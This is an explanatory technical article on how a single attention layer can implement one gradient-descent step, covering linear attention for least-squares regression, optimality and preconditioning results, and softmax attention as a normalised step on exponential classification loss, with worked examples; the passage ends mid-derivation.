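# How a single attention layer can perform one optimisation step: scores, softmax weights and the update direction

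## What an attention layer computes and what a gradient step is

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and its attention layers pass information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models build on it. Gradient descent is the standard way to fit such a network, or any other model with adjustable numbers, to data. It finds the direction in which a small change to the numbers lowers the error fastest, moves them a step in that direction, and repeats.

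Engineers normally use gradient descent only to train a transformer. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the attention layers run without it. Since 2022, though, several groups have shown that an attention layer with the right fixed parameters can itself perform a gradient step on a small model defined by the examples in its input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives such parameters for linear regression and a simplified layer.

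Interest in linking attention to gradient descent comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. In-context learning appeared somewhat by surprise, so a firm link to gradient descent, which is decades old and well understood, would be valuable. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) acknowledge this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, but go on to doubt the link.

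### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer stores each item of its input, called a token, as a vector (a list of numbers). A token is a word or piece of a word in a language model, but a data point in most of the mathematical work on attention as optimisation.

An attention layer multiplies each token vector $z$ by three parameter matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, to get a query $Qz$, a key $Kz$ and a value $Vz$. To update a token, the layer computes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token in the input (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up the results). Each inner product is the attention score of that query and key. The score is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions.

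The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into attention weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, and their values are the numbers 10, 20 and 30. The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and a weighted sum of about 14.2.

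Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the weights, because each exponential grows by the same factor $e^{100}$, which cancels in the fraction. Derivations that connect attention with optimisation often use this shift invariance to discard terms that are the same for every score. For example, suppose the weights should fall off with the squared distance between an example $x_i$ and a query point $x_q$, so that the score is $-\tfrac12\|x_i-x_q\|^2$. This expands to $x_i^\top x_q-\tfrac12\|x_i\|^2-\tfrac12\|x_q\|^2$. If all the examples have the same length, the last two terms are the same for every score and cancel in the softmax, so the inner product $x_i^\top x_q$ gives the same weights.

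Multiplying the scores does change the weights. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the largest weight in the example from 0.67 to 0.87, and larger factors push it towards one. Vaswani and colleagues divide every score by the square root of the dimension of the key vectors because inner products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large. They suspected that large scores make the gradients of softmax almost vanish, which hampers training. The KQ matrix defined below can absorb this constant, and much of the theoretical work leaves it out.

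### The whole layer in one formula

Two ingredients are still missing. The first is the residual connection. An output matrix $O$ maps the weighted sum of values to a vector of the same length as a token, and the layer adds this vector to the token instead of replacing the token with it. A gradient step also adds a change to an old value, so the residual connection is a natural way to implement one.

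Second, a layer usually runs several copies of the procedure side by side, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original design had eight heads per layer, and its formula stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as summing a separate contribution from each head.

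Write $Z$ for the matrix whose columns are the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that the layer draws on, and $z_q$ for the token that it updates. A layer with $H$ heads then computes

$$z_q \;\leftarrow\; z_q+\sum_{h=1}^{H} O_hV_h\,Z\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(Z^\top K_h^\top Q_h\,z_q\right).$$

The four matrices of a head enter this formula only as two products. The KQ matrix, $K_h^\top Q_h$, determines the scores, and so which tokens the head attends to. The OV matrix, $O_hV_h$, determines what the head writes into $z_q$ when it attends to a given token. This split goes back to Elhage and colleagues, and He, Pan and colleagues (2025) use it in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* to work out what their trained layers do. A proof that a layer can perform some computation therefore needs to specify only these two matrices per head. Zhang and Cao (2026), for instance, use a single combined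 matrix for keys and queries throughout *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*.

A mask excludes tokens from an attention layer's sum by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Language models use masks to block tokens that come later in the text. In work on attention as optimisation, the mask often also stops $z_q$ from attending to itself, so the sum runs over only the examples.

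Much of the theory studies linear attention, which drops softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Theorists like linear attention because it makes the algebra far easier. But softmax has remained the standard choice from the first transformer to current language models, as Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) stress in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, so a result about linear attention does not automatically carry over to softmax attention. Full transformers also contain feed-forward networks that process each token separately. Many analyses leave these out because only attention moves information between tokens.

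### One step of gradient descent

A loss is a function that measures how badly a model fits some data, given the current values of its parameters. Its gradient is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A step of gradient descent therefore subtracts it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the positive number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

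Take a model with two parameters that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for an input $(x_1,x_2)$, and two data points: the input $(1,0)$ with the answer 2, and the input $(1,1)$ with the answer 3. The squared-error loss, with the customary factor of one half, is

$$L(w)=\tfrac14\left[(w_1-2)^2+(w_1+w_2-3)^2\right].$$

At the starting point $w=(0,0)$, both predictions are zero and the loss is 3.25. The gradient there is $(-2.5,-1.5)$. With a step size of 0.4, the parameters move to $(1,\,0.6)$ and the loss falls to 0.74. The parameters $(2,1)$ fit perfectly, so one step covers a good part of the distance. A step size of 2 would overshoot to $(5,3)$ and raise the loss to 8.5, higher than at the start.

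The iterate is whatever an optimisation step changes, here the vector $w$. The update direction is the direction in which the step moves the iterate, here $(2.5,1.5)$ or any positive multiple of it.

This direction is half of $2\cdot(1,0)+3\cdot(1,1)$, a sum in which each data point contributes its input vector multiplied by the target minus the current prediction. An attention layer also computes a sum over data points, where each point contributes a vector multiplied by a number. The proofs that a layer can perform a gradient step rely on choosing its KQ and OV matrices so that the two sums agree.

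### The prompt as a small dataset

For this to work, the layer's input must contain the data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien". A capable model continues with "dog". Such a prompt is a small dataset of solved examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, called the context examples, followed by an input $x_q$ whose answer is missing. The token that holds $x_q$ is called the query token, which is different from the query vector that the layer computes for each token it updates.

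Mathematical studies use tokens made of numbers instead of words. For example, He and colleagues form each token by stacking an input on top of its answer. The query token has a zero where its answer should be, and the layer replaces that zero with the model's prediction. Zhang and Cao instead put a whole weight vector in the last token, and the layer returns an improved version of it.

Learning happens on two levels, and the literature uses the same words for both. On the outer level, engineers train the transformer by computing a loss over many prompts and adjusting the matrices $K$, $Q$, $V$ and $O$ to lower it. On the inner level, the matrices stay fixed and the network adapts to one prompt during a single forward pass (one run from input to output). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call these the outer and inner loops in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced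 GPT-3. They deliberately left open whether the inner loop learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from the training data.

The training loss measures the error in the transformer's predictions across tasks, while the in-context loss measures how well a small model, such as a linear classifier, fits the context examples in one prompt. The gradient step inside the forward pass is a step on the in-context loss. The layer computes a weighted sum without differentiating anything, but this sum has been found to match the result of differentiating the in-context loss and taking a step.

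Experiments gave reason to look for such an algorithm. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on prompts built from random linear functions of 20 variables. On new functions, it came close to the accuracy of least squares, the best possible method for this problem, with a normalised squared error of 0.0006 when given 40 context examples. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because even the closest of the 32 million random functions used in training would have left an error of about 0.2. So the network computes its answer from the prompt. But its accuracy does not show how, since quite different procedures can reach similar errors.

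A common rival to the gradient-step description is that attention performs kernel regression. A kernel regressor predicts the answer to a query by averaging the known answers, each weighted by how similar its example is to the query. The kernel measures similarity, and its bandwidth sets how quickly the weight drops as examples become less similar. The calculation above, with the answers 10, 20 and 30 and a prediction of 14.2, has this form, as does any softmax head that scores examples by similarity and reads out their answers. The two descriptions can both be true of the same formula.

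### What a claimed match amounts to

Four questions bring out what any proposed match between an attention layer and a gradient step says.

- What is the iterate? It may be a weight vector written out in a token, a predictor that shows up only through its answer to the query, or the query token itself.
- What is the loss? Squared error and the various classification losses have different gradients, so they demand different things of the layer.
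- What do the scores and weights stand for? A score may express how similar an example is to the query, or how badly the current classifier handles that example.
- Is the match exact? Some equalities hold for every input. Others need a particular starting point or tokens of equal length, or hold only approximately.

Even good answers to all four questions leave open how strong a claim the result supports. The weakest claim is that some choice of matrices makes the layer's output equal a gradient step. A construction, meaning a set of weights written down by hand, proves this. A stronger claim is that training produces such a layer, which requires a theorem about the training process or a comparison between trained weights and the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues distinguish the two claims in their section titles, writing first that linear attention "can emulate" gradient descent and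 then that trained transformers "do mimic" it. Dragutinović and colleagues likewise first show that attention is "expressive enough" and then treat whether trained models contain the solution as a separate, empirical question.

The strongest claim is about deployed language models. Shen and colleagues object that people often infer it from experiments in a different setting. Most of the supporting experiments train small transformers only on lists of examples from one narrow family of tasks, such as linear regression, and test them on the same family. Language models learn from ordinary text, in which such lists are at most a small part, so weights that suit the first setting need not arise in the second. The version of the claim that Shen and colleagues dispute covers any pretrained weights and any well-defined task, so evidence against it does not rule out the more modest idea that some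 heads in some models do something close to a gradient step.

More recent work tends to treat the claims separately. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study prompts that contain earlier outputs and a rating for each. They construct attention weights that reproduce the update of a reinforcement-learning method, and state that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. They then measure how strong the correspondence is in several large language models.

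## Linear attention and one step of least squares

The simplest case in which attention exactly matches gradient descent is linear attention applied to linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues posted this result in 2022 and published it at ICML in 2023. They needed only a single attention layer without softmax to carry out one step, whereas Akyürek and colleagues, who pursued the same idea in parallel, needed several layers with feed-forward networks. Von Oswald and colleagues built on 2021 work by Schlag and colleagues, which showed that linear attention is equivalent to "fast weights", a proposal from the early 1990s in which a network builds a small temporary linear model as it reads its input.

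### The construction

Let the in-context loss be the squared error of a linear model with weight vector $w$ on the $n$ context examples. The loss and its gradient are

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each example contributes its error times its input. At $w=0$ every prediction is zero, so the error on example $i$ is $-y_i$, and one step of size $\eta$ leads to $w_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The updated model's prediction for the query is then

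$$w_1^\top x_q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

The right-hand side is now a sum of the known answers, each multiplied by the inner product of its input with the query input. It no longer contains a weight vector. Linear attention can compute this sum if the scores are $x_i^\top x_q$, the values are the answers and the output matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/n$.

Von Oswald and colleagues use stacked tokens, $(x_i,y_i)$ for the examples and $(x_q,0)$ for the query. For single-number answers and a start at zero, their matrices are

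$$K=Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad O=\frac{\eta}{n}\,I.$$

The matrices $K$ and $Q$ preserve the input and set the answer to zero, so the score of example $i$ is $x_i^\top x_q$. The matrix $V$ sets the input to zero and reverses the sign of the answer. The layer therefore leaves $x_q$ unchanged and replaces the zero beneath it with $-w_1^\top x_q$. Multiplying this entry by $-1$ gives exactly the prediction $w_1^\top x_q$ for every prompt.

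Suppose two examples have inputs 1 and 2 and answers 2 and 4, the query input is 3 and the step size is $\eta=0.4$. The scores are $1\cdot3=3$ and $2\cdot3=6$, and the sum of the answers weighted by these scores is $2\cdot3+4\cdot6=30$. Since $\eta/n=0.2$, the layer returns $0.2\times30=6$. Gradient descent gives the same prediction. The gradient at $w=0$ is $-(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)/2=-5$, so one step moves $w$ to 2, and the prediction for the query is $2\cdot3=6$. Softmax would return a weighted average of the answers, which cannot exceed 4. With the same scores, its weights would be about 0.05 and 0.95, and it would return about 3.9.

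In this example, one step reaches the exact solution because 0.4 is the ideal step size for these two inputs. If the inputs and answers were doubled, the same layer would move $w$ to 8, although the right value would still be 2. The step size is part of the layer's parameters, so it is the same for every prompt.

The minus sign in $V$ matters when there is more than one layer. The layer updates the context tokens as well as the query token, subtracting the new model's prediction from each answer. Token $j$ then holds the residual $y_j-w_1^\top x_j$ in place of $y_j$. A second copy of the layer fits these residuals, which amounts to a second gradient step. With a step size of 0.2 in the example, the first layer predicts 3 and leaves residuals of 1 and 2. The second adds $0.1\times(1\cdot3+2\cdot6)=1.5$, which brings the prediction to 4.5, the same as two steps of gradient descent.

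### Other readings of the same sum

The formula for one step of gradient descent is also a form of kernel smoothing, with the inner product as the measure of similarity and a plain sum in place of the average. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the reading too narrow, because it covers only a single layer, while gradient descent also describes how a stack of layers changes the answers.

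The loss is also ambiguous, because a first step from $w=0$ is the same for the squared error and for the linear loss $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,w^\top x_i$. The linear loss falls as predictions grow in the direction of the answers, however large they already are. Its gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ for every $w$, which is also the gradient of the squared error at $w=0$. Later steps differ because steps on the squared error shrink as the fit improves, while steps on the linear loss stay the same size.

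### Comparing trained layers with the construction

To check whether training finds such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. For each prompt they drew a new weight vector from a normal distribution, drew the inputs uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and computed the answers without noise. The training loss was the squared error on the query alone. They used the constructed layer as the control and searched for the step size that gave it the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks.

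On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained and constructed layers reached the same loss. Two layers with equal average loss can still err on different prompts, but these layers' predictions were also nearly identical when compared prompt by prompt. A further comparison used the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input, called sensitivities. Because both layers are linear in the query, each layer's sensitivity is the weight vector it has implicitly fitted to the prompt. These vectors pointed in almost the same direction and lay very close together. The trained layer therefore fits nearly the same linear model as gradient descent, and the agreement is not confined to the queries tested.

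These measures cover only inputs and outputs. The authors point out that the underlying algorithms could still differ, and three further tests address this.

One test compares the trained parameters directly with the constructed ones. Only the KQ and OV matrices affect the output of a linear-attention layer, so training does not determine $K$, $Q$, $V$ and $O$ individually. Even the two products are fixed only up to scale, because multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore divided the trained KQ matrix by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the OV matrix by the same number. The rescaled matrices looked like the constructed ones by eye. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed matrices also had the same loss as both. If training had found a different way to make the same predictions, the averaged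 layer would probably have had a higher loss.

The trained layer might also have learned a shortcut that resembles gradient descent only on the training data. To test for this, the researchers widened or narrowed the range of the inputs, rescaled the true weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training. The trained layer and gradient descent performed equally well or badly in every test. Both failed on large inputs because the fixed step size was too large, as it was when the inputs were doubled in the small example above.

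Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for only one application. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly, because their step sizes were suited to a single step. With every update scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps. This result makes it more plausible that the layer had learned a reusable update rule. It also favours squared error over the alternative loss, under which the updates would never shrink and the predictions would grow without limit.

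### Deeper networks and other prompts

Trained transformers with several layers no longer match plain gradient descent. A looped transformer that applied one trained layer twice beat two steps of gradient descent, and a network with five different layers beat five steps. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the advantage to the layers changing the inputs as well as updating the answers. Each layer replaces $x_j$ with $(I-\gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the context inputs and $\gamma$ is a small positive number.

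This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most. Those directions normally force gradient descent to take short steps, which slows progress in all the others. With this change to the inputs, a variant called GD++ matched the looped network almost perfectly. It also matched the five-layer network once each layer had its own tuned step size and $\gamma$. But for the five-layer network, simple rescaling was no longer enough to let the trained and constructed weights be averaged without raising the loss, so the evidence that both sets of weights implement the same algorithm is weaker there.

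Small networks may also use methods other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) studies a transformer with masked linear attention on regression with a slope and an intercept, and describes it as implementing the closed-form solution, which gives the best-fitting line directly. Gradient descent needed four steps to reach a comparable error, and the network seemed too simple to carry out four steps under the known construction.

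The basic experiment looks artificial because its targets are linear and its tokens already contain both an input and its answer. To handle non-linear targets, von Oswald and colleagues placed a feed-forward network before the attention layer and trained the two together on sine waves, with 10 points per prompt. The gradient step then updates a linear model of the features that the feed-forward network computes. The trained model closely resembled a separately trained network whose last layer takes one gradient step on each new task.

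When the researchers split inputs and answers into separate tokens, as in a text prompt, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent, and training took about ten times as long. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token. The researchers interpret this as the first layer copying answers next to their inputs, so that only the second layer can perform a gradient step. They could not get this network to train without softmax in the first layer, although softmax had weakened the match with gradient descent in their single-layer trials.

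### Why the start at zero matters

Gradient descent can start anywhere, but the version that fits an ordinary prompt starts at zero. For any other starting point $w_0$, the matrix $V$ must contain $w_0$ so that the layer can compute the errors $w_0^\top x_i-y_i$. The query token must also contain $-w_0^\top x_q$ in place of its missing answer, where an ordinary prompt has a zero. Starting at zero also gives the query token a value of zero, so the token adds nothing to the sum even if no mask excludes it.

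This is harmless when the true weight vectors of different tasks scatter around zero, as they do in most of the theory, but it increases the error when the tasks have something in common. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, let the true weights scatter around a non-zero mean and proved that a single linear-attention layer then has an extra error that no choice of parameters can remove. This error grows with the square of the mean's size and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

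With 20-dimensional standard normal inputs, 40 noise-free examples, and true weights with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate, the lower bound on the extra squared error is about 32. Ignoring the examples and always predicting with the mean weights gives an error of only 20. Zhang and colleagues show that adding a linear version of the feed-forward network solves the problem. The best such block in effect performs one gradient step from a starting point learned in training. Results about attention alone can therefore understate what a complete transformer block can do.

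### One step as the best possible solution

Trained layers resemble the construction for a reason that Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, were able to prove. They consider one head of linear attention whose output at the query token passes through a final linear read-out, with the query token masked out of the sum. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, meaning that all coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. So does the true weight vector, which is new for each prompt, and the answers contain normal noise. Under these assumptions, every choice of parameters that minimises the expected training loss makes the layer output

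$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$$

for one particular positive $\eta$. This is one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss, with the factor $1/n$ absorbed into $\eta$.

The proof starts from the best predictor of any kind, which for this data is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large weights. The training loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the ridge solution and the weight vector that the layer implicitly fits. The layer cannot make this distance zero, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, while the layer can only multiply and add. The remaining step is to find the closest approximation that the layer can compute.

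The proof uses two symmetries of the data. Reversing the signs of the true weights and the noise reverses the sign of every answer and leaves the data equally likely, so terms with an odd number of answers average to zero. Rotating the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, so all directions are equivalent. Mahankali and colleagues use these symmetries to show that the training loss has the same gradient, for all parameter values, as a loss that measures the distance to $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$ instead of to the ridge solution. The layer can produce $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$ exactly, so doing so minimises the training loss.

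The optimum is thus the best one layer of this kind can do, which may still be poor. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem for data without noise. For $n$ examples with standard inputs in $d$ dimensions, their formula gives a step size of $n/(n+d+1)$ on the averaged loss. This step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the squared error from always predicting zero. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, about half of the error remains, although ordinary least squares would remove all of it. With 100 examples, about a tenth remains.

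The training loss is not convex, so gradient descent could stall away from the global minimum, and a theorem about that minimum does not rule this out. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that, in the limit of infinitely small steps and infinitely many prompts, gradient descent converges to the global minimum from starting points that keep the sizes of the two matrix products in balance. Some random initialisations meet this condition, but the paper does not settle whether training converges from others. Linear attention has remained a standard setting for such analyses. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses it for the same regression task, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends results for linear attention to softmax attention on very long prompts.

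### Preconditioning for uneven inputs

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a single step size doesn't suit every direction. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$, which gives each direction its own step size. An attention layer can include $A$ in its KQ matrix, which changes the score of example $i$ from $x_i^\top x_q$ to $x_i^\top A\,x_q$.

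Ahn and colleagues worked out the best $A$ for noise-free data when the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the true weights are standard normal. In a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the optimal step size is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose two directions have variances 4 and 1. For very long prompts, the step sizes approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances, so $A$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$. With 10 examples, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63, and with two examples, about 0.12 and 0.25. The second term in the denominator shortens the steps when the prompt has too little data to support longer ones, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

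Mahankali and colleagues obtain exactly $\Sigma^{-1}$, up to a positive factor, for prompts of any length. They assume that the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. A linear change of variables then turns the problem into the standard one, so they can reuse their first theorem. In both results, training sets the preconditioner for a whole family of prompts, and the layer does not compute the covariance of each particular prompt.

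Changing the target function affects the optimal layer much less than changing the input distribution does. With standard normal inputs, Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear target with random non-linear functions, such as neural networks with random weights, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation or sign reversal. The optimal layer still takes one step of gradient descent on a linear regression model, possibly with a different step size, even though the targets are not linear. Because this step is the best that one layer of linear attention can do on these tasks, finding it in a trained layer is not evidence that the task was linear.

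### Layers designed to optimise

Researchers have also deliberately built this idea into language models. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replace the single gradient step with a numerical solver that, at every token, finds the best regularised least-squares map from all the keys so far to their values. At one billion parameters, their model predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer but was worse at retrieving facts from its context, with 42% accuracy against 52%. Test-time training layers instead use gradient descent to adjust a small inner network as they process text, so that it maps each key to its value, then apply it to the query. If the inner network is a single linear map that starts at zero, the layer is exactly linear attention. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extend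 this to a wide class of inner networks and question whether the inner optimisation explains why the layers work. Taking extra inner steps in a trained model lowered the inner loss but worsened the model's results. When they retrained a language model with inner gradient ascent instead of descent, which made the inner fit worse at each step, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) was 16.19, slightly better than the original 16.43. Reversing the sign did no harm because the rest of the network could learn values with the opposite sign. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80.

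## Softmax attention and one normalised gradient step on a classification loss

Softmax weights are always positive, but the errors that weight the examples in a least-squares gradient can have either sign. With the usual classification losses, every example enters the update direction with a positive weight, because the loss falls whenever an example moves further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. In May 2026, Zhang and Cao used this to prove that a single softmax head can take an exact gradient step on such a loss, with the gradient divided by the current loss.

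### The loss and the input

Each context example has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ predicts $+1$ when $\theta^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The margin of an example is $y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Zhang and Cao multiply each input by its label to get a signed example $z_i=y_ix_i$, so the margin is $\theta^\top z_i$.

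Their in-context loss is the exponential loss,

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\theta^\top z_i}.$$

Before the division by $n$, an example with margin 2 contributes 0.14, one on the boundary contributes 1, and one with margin $-2$ contributes 7.4. The paper's title refers to logistic regression, which normally means the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for margin $m$. Zhang and Cao explain in a footnote that they follow a convention in optimisation theory of treating the logistic and exponential losses together, because both decay exponentially at large margins. The two losses differ at small and negative margins, and the exact result holds only for the exponential loss.

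The layer's input has $n+1$ columns, one per token:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}z_1&z_2&\cdots&z_n&0\\0&0&\cdots&0&\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $d$-dimensional inputs, each token has $2d$ entries. The top halves hold the data. The last column is the query token, and its bottom half holds the current classifier $\theta$, the iterate. The layer's task is to return a better $\theta$, and the prompt contains no input with a missing label. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) introduced this task for linear regression in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* and called it "in-context weight prediction".

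The head's KQ matrix $W$ and OV matrix $V$ are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-I\\A_1&A_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\\alpha I&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is any positive number, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ can be any $d\times d$ matrices.

### From scores to the new classifier

The score of context token $i$ for the query token is

$$s_i=\begin{pmatrix}z_i\\0\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}W\begin{pmatrix}0\\\theta\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}z_i\\0\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}-\theta\\A_2\theta\end{pmatrix}=-\theta^\top z_i.$$

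This is the negative margin, so the score is highest for the examples on which the current classifier does worst. In the least-squares construction, the score instead measured how similar an example was to the query input.

Softmax turns these scores into the weights

$$a_i=\frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}=\frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{n\,L(\theta)}.$$

The numerator is the loss on example $i$ and the denominator is the total loss on all the examples. Each attention weight is therefore that example's share of the total loss. (The written proof in the paper's appendix drops the $n$ at this point, a slip that does not affect the theorem.)

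The matrix $V$ multiplies the top half of a token by $\alpha$ and places the result in the bottom half. The weighted sum of values therefore has $\alpha\sum_i a_iz_i$ in its bottom half and zero in its top half.

It remains to compare this sum with the gradient. The derivative of $e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$ with respect to $\theta$ is $-e^{-\theta^\top z_i}z_i$, so

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}z_i}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iz_i.$$

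The residual connection adds the layer's output to the old token, which gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iz_i=\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}.$$

This completes the proof for one layer. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the equality holds for every starting classifier and every set of examples, including sets that no linear classifier can separate. The number $\alpha$ in the OV matrix is the step size.

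Equivalently, the layer takes a plain gradient step on the logarithm of the loss, because $\nabla L/L$ is the gradient of $\log L$. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, had already analysed gradient descent in this form, without reference to transformers. For the exponential loss, they write each update as a sum of signed examples weighted by a probability vector. This vector is the gradient of a log-sum-exp function, so it is given by the softmax formula.

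The same weights are older still. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s, combines many simple classifiers and trains each new one on reweighted examples. As *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) sets out, the weight of an example is its exponential loss under the classifiers so far, divided by the total. AdaBoost uses these weights to find the next simple classifier, whereas the attention layer uses them to average the examples. In both cases they determine exactly how the loss responds to a change. If $\theta$ moves by $\Delta$, then

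$$L(\theta+\Delta)=L(\theta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,e^{-\Delta^\top z_i}.$$

An example with a small share of the loss therefore has little influence on whether a short step succeeds.

### A worked example

Take three examples in two dimensions and the classifier $\theta=(1,0)$, which uses only the first coordinate.

| Input | Label | Signed example | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $+1$ | $(1,1)$ | $-1$ | 0.090 |
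| $(0,1)$ | $+1$ | $(0,1)$ | $0$ | 0.245 |
| $(1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $(-1,1)$ | $1$ | 0.665 |

The classifier gets the first example right and the third wrong, and the second lies on its boundary. The third example accounts for two thirds of the total loss, so it gets two thirds of the attention. The weighted mean of the signed examples is

$$0.090\,(1,1)+0.245\,(0,1)+0.665\,(-1,1)=(-0.575,\,1).$$

With a step size of 0.5, the classifier moves to $(0.712,\,0.5)$ and the loss falls from 1.362 to 0.714. The third example's margin rises from $-1$ to $-0.21$, and a second step would make it positive.

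A plain gradient step goes in the same direction, but its length is multiplied by the current loss. With the same step size, it leads to $(0.608,\,0.681)$ and a loss of 0.570. The plain step reaches a lower loss here because the current loss happens to exceed 1, which makes the step longer.

The normalised and plain steps differ greatly in size when the loss is very small or very large. At $\theta=(0,5)$ all three margins are 5 and the loss is 0.0067. The normalised step moves the classifier by 0.5, but the plain step moves it by only 0.003. At $\theta=(10,0)$ the classifier badly misclassifies the third example and the loss is about 7,300. The normalised step moves each coordinate by about 0.5, while the plain step moves the classifier to about $(-3661,\,3671)$. A weighted mean can never be longer than the longest signed example, so the softmax layer cannot take such a large step.

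Softmax attention with fixed matrices also cannot reproduce the plain gradient step. If every margin rises by the same amount, the plain gradient shrinks but the softmax weights stay the same, because dividing by the softmax denominator removes the size of the total loss.

### What the lower blocks, the mask and the scale do

The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ multiply the bottom half of the key token, which is zero in every context token. In a single layer, they therefore do not affect the query token's scores.

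With several layers the argument needs more care, because each layer updates the context tokens too. A context token starts with zeros in its bottom half, so all its scores are equal and it gives every example the same weight. It therefore writes $\alpha$ times the plain mean of the signed examples into its bottom half. That is exactly one normalised gradient step from $\theta=0$, and the result, call it $u$, is the same in every context token. In the next layer the query token's scores become

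$$-\theta^\top z_i+u^\top A_2\theta.$$

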